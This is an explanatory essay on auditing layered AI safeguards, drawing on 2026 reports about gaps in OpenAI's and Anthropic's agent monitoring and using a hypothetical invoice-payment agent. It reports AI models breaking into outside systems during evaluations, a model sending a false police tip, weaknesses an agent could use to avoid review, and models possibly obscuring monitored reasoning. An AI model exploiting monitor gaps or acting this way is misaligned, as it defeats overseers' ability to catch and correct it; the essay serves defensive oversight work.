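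Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward process and went unnoticed through the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. After discovering the first problem, Anthropic still did not have a process that reliably prevented the next.

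Even a check that works perfectly will miss problems in records it doesn't receive. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research ran the test from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They say they focused on how much agent activity the system monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

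*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. But according to Diario TI, about 10% of the Codex traffic that was meant to be monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Other internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models reached the models through a different interface, and the evaluators estimated that only 75% to 94% of it was eligible, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. They also found weaknesses that an agent could in principle have used to avoid review.

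A monitor's average coverage is a poor measure of safety if the most dangerous work is in the part it doesn't read. A monitor that reads a random 90% of an agent's work and catches 80% of the misconduct it reads would catch 72% of the total, not much less than the 80% it would catch by reading everything. But the unread part is rarely random. At Anthropic, the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude broke into outside systems were in the part of its traffic that the company only sampled.

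The review itself could also create false confidence, because people may know that outside experts tested OpenAI's monitoring without knowing how well it works today. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that only OpenAI received the full 61-page report, that the company could redact the public summary, and that the evaluators weren't free to disclose any redactions.

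A coverage audit is the obvious test for such gaps. The auditor lists everything the agents did, using a source outside the monitoring system, such as billing records or bank statements, and counts how many of those actions have a completed review. For the invoice company, that means looking for a verdict from the reasoning check for every payment on the bank statement. The check's own records wouldn't work as the source, because a payment the check never received wouldn't appear in them.

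Anthropic's search for incidents shows that a starting list can be incomplete. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in among them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage passed 9.2 million to Claude for review, and Claude identified only the same four incidents as serious.

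The wider search is much better evidence than the first one. It found all four known cases, which is a useful check on the method, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

How much activity a monitor covers is only one of three measures Google DeepMind has proposed. The others are how well it detects misconduct and how long people take to respond. That response can be slow. Diario TI reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the company didn't detect it until 28 September. So an audit should record both whether the monitor raised an alert and when somebody read it.

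To find out whether a check has weakened, the company needs to repeat the same test over time. It could keep a private set of planted frauds and rerun the test whenever the agent's model, the monitor or the harness changes. A drop in the share caught from 80% to 60% would be a warning even if the number of real alarms had stayed the same. A steady score is less conclusive. In its research on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI warns that evaluations could overestimate safety if agents learn to reshape or obscure their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it.

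### Crediting the wrong safeguard

A system can be safe for a different reason than people think. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models concluded that catastrophic harm was unlikely. METR reviewed the section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In the review, published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. According to Diario TI, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. They pointed to areas where monitoring had reduced coverage, weaknesses in the monitoring, and human review that ran days late.

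The review was fairly lightweight, relied only on Anthropic's own report, and needed the company's permission for publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. The two explanations it distinguishes for the low risk lead to different forecasts. If monitors are keeping the risk low, a more capable model may be safe under the same monitors. But if the risk is low because the current model isn't good enough at acting covertly, the next one may be dangerous under those monitors, and the clean record so far is no evidence against that.

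The next models may also arrive quickly. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

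Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this mistake easier to avoid because it argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. For severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across everything a model does, the report claims only that such harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can therefore ask what assurance would remain if the claim about capabilities stopped being true.

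The invoice company might make the same mistake after a year without fraud. The reasoning check may have stopped fraudsters, or they may not have found out that an AI agent was paying the invoices. The company can test this by sending fraudulent invoices to a simulated company with a pretend bank and switching the reasoning check off for half of them. If the agent refuses nearly all the frauds with the check off, the check deserves little credit for the year without fraud.

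That comparison covers only today's agent. The company could repeat it with a stronger model, or with an agent instructed to get fraudulent payments past the checks. Suppose no fraudulent payments get through in 500 ordinary runs, with or without the extra check. In another 500 runs with the agent instructed to commit fraud, 200 get through without the check and 150 with it. The check would then have contributed nothing to the good record in ordinary runs, and would prevent only a quarter of the losses if the agent tried to defraud the company.

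The simulation has to be properly isolated. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation that ran without the usual safeguards. Claude's four break-ins also happened while the models were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. So before switching off a layer of safeguards, testers should confirm the isolation from outside the test, for example by attempting a connection themselves.

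### Why add layers anyway?

Knight and Leveson's data are the best-known evidence against assuming that software fails independently, but they are also strong evidence for adding a second version. On average, each of their programs failed 702 times in a million cases, while a randomly chosen pair failed together only about 13 times, a 54-fold improvement. Independence would have predicted about 0.4 shared failures, so multiplying the programs' failure rates greatly exaggerates the benefit of a second version.

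Knight and Leveson claimed only that multi-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. They were also careful about how far their result extends, because it came from short programs that students wrote to solve a single problem. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they replied that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

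AI checks may do worse than those programs because a fraudster who learns how one check works will look for invoices that get past the other, whereas nobody is looking for inputs on which two student programs both fail. But designers can choose checks, such as a supplier register and a monitor of the reasoning trace, that differ much more than two programs written from the same specification. The covariance may then be small or even negative.

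A second layer can also reveal that the first has failed. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Similarly, when the reasoning check catches a fraud that the filter passed, the company learns of a gap in the filter and can use the case to improve it. The company wouldn't learn about frauds that both checks miss, so it would still need the weekly audit that the finance director wanted to cancel.
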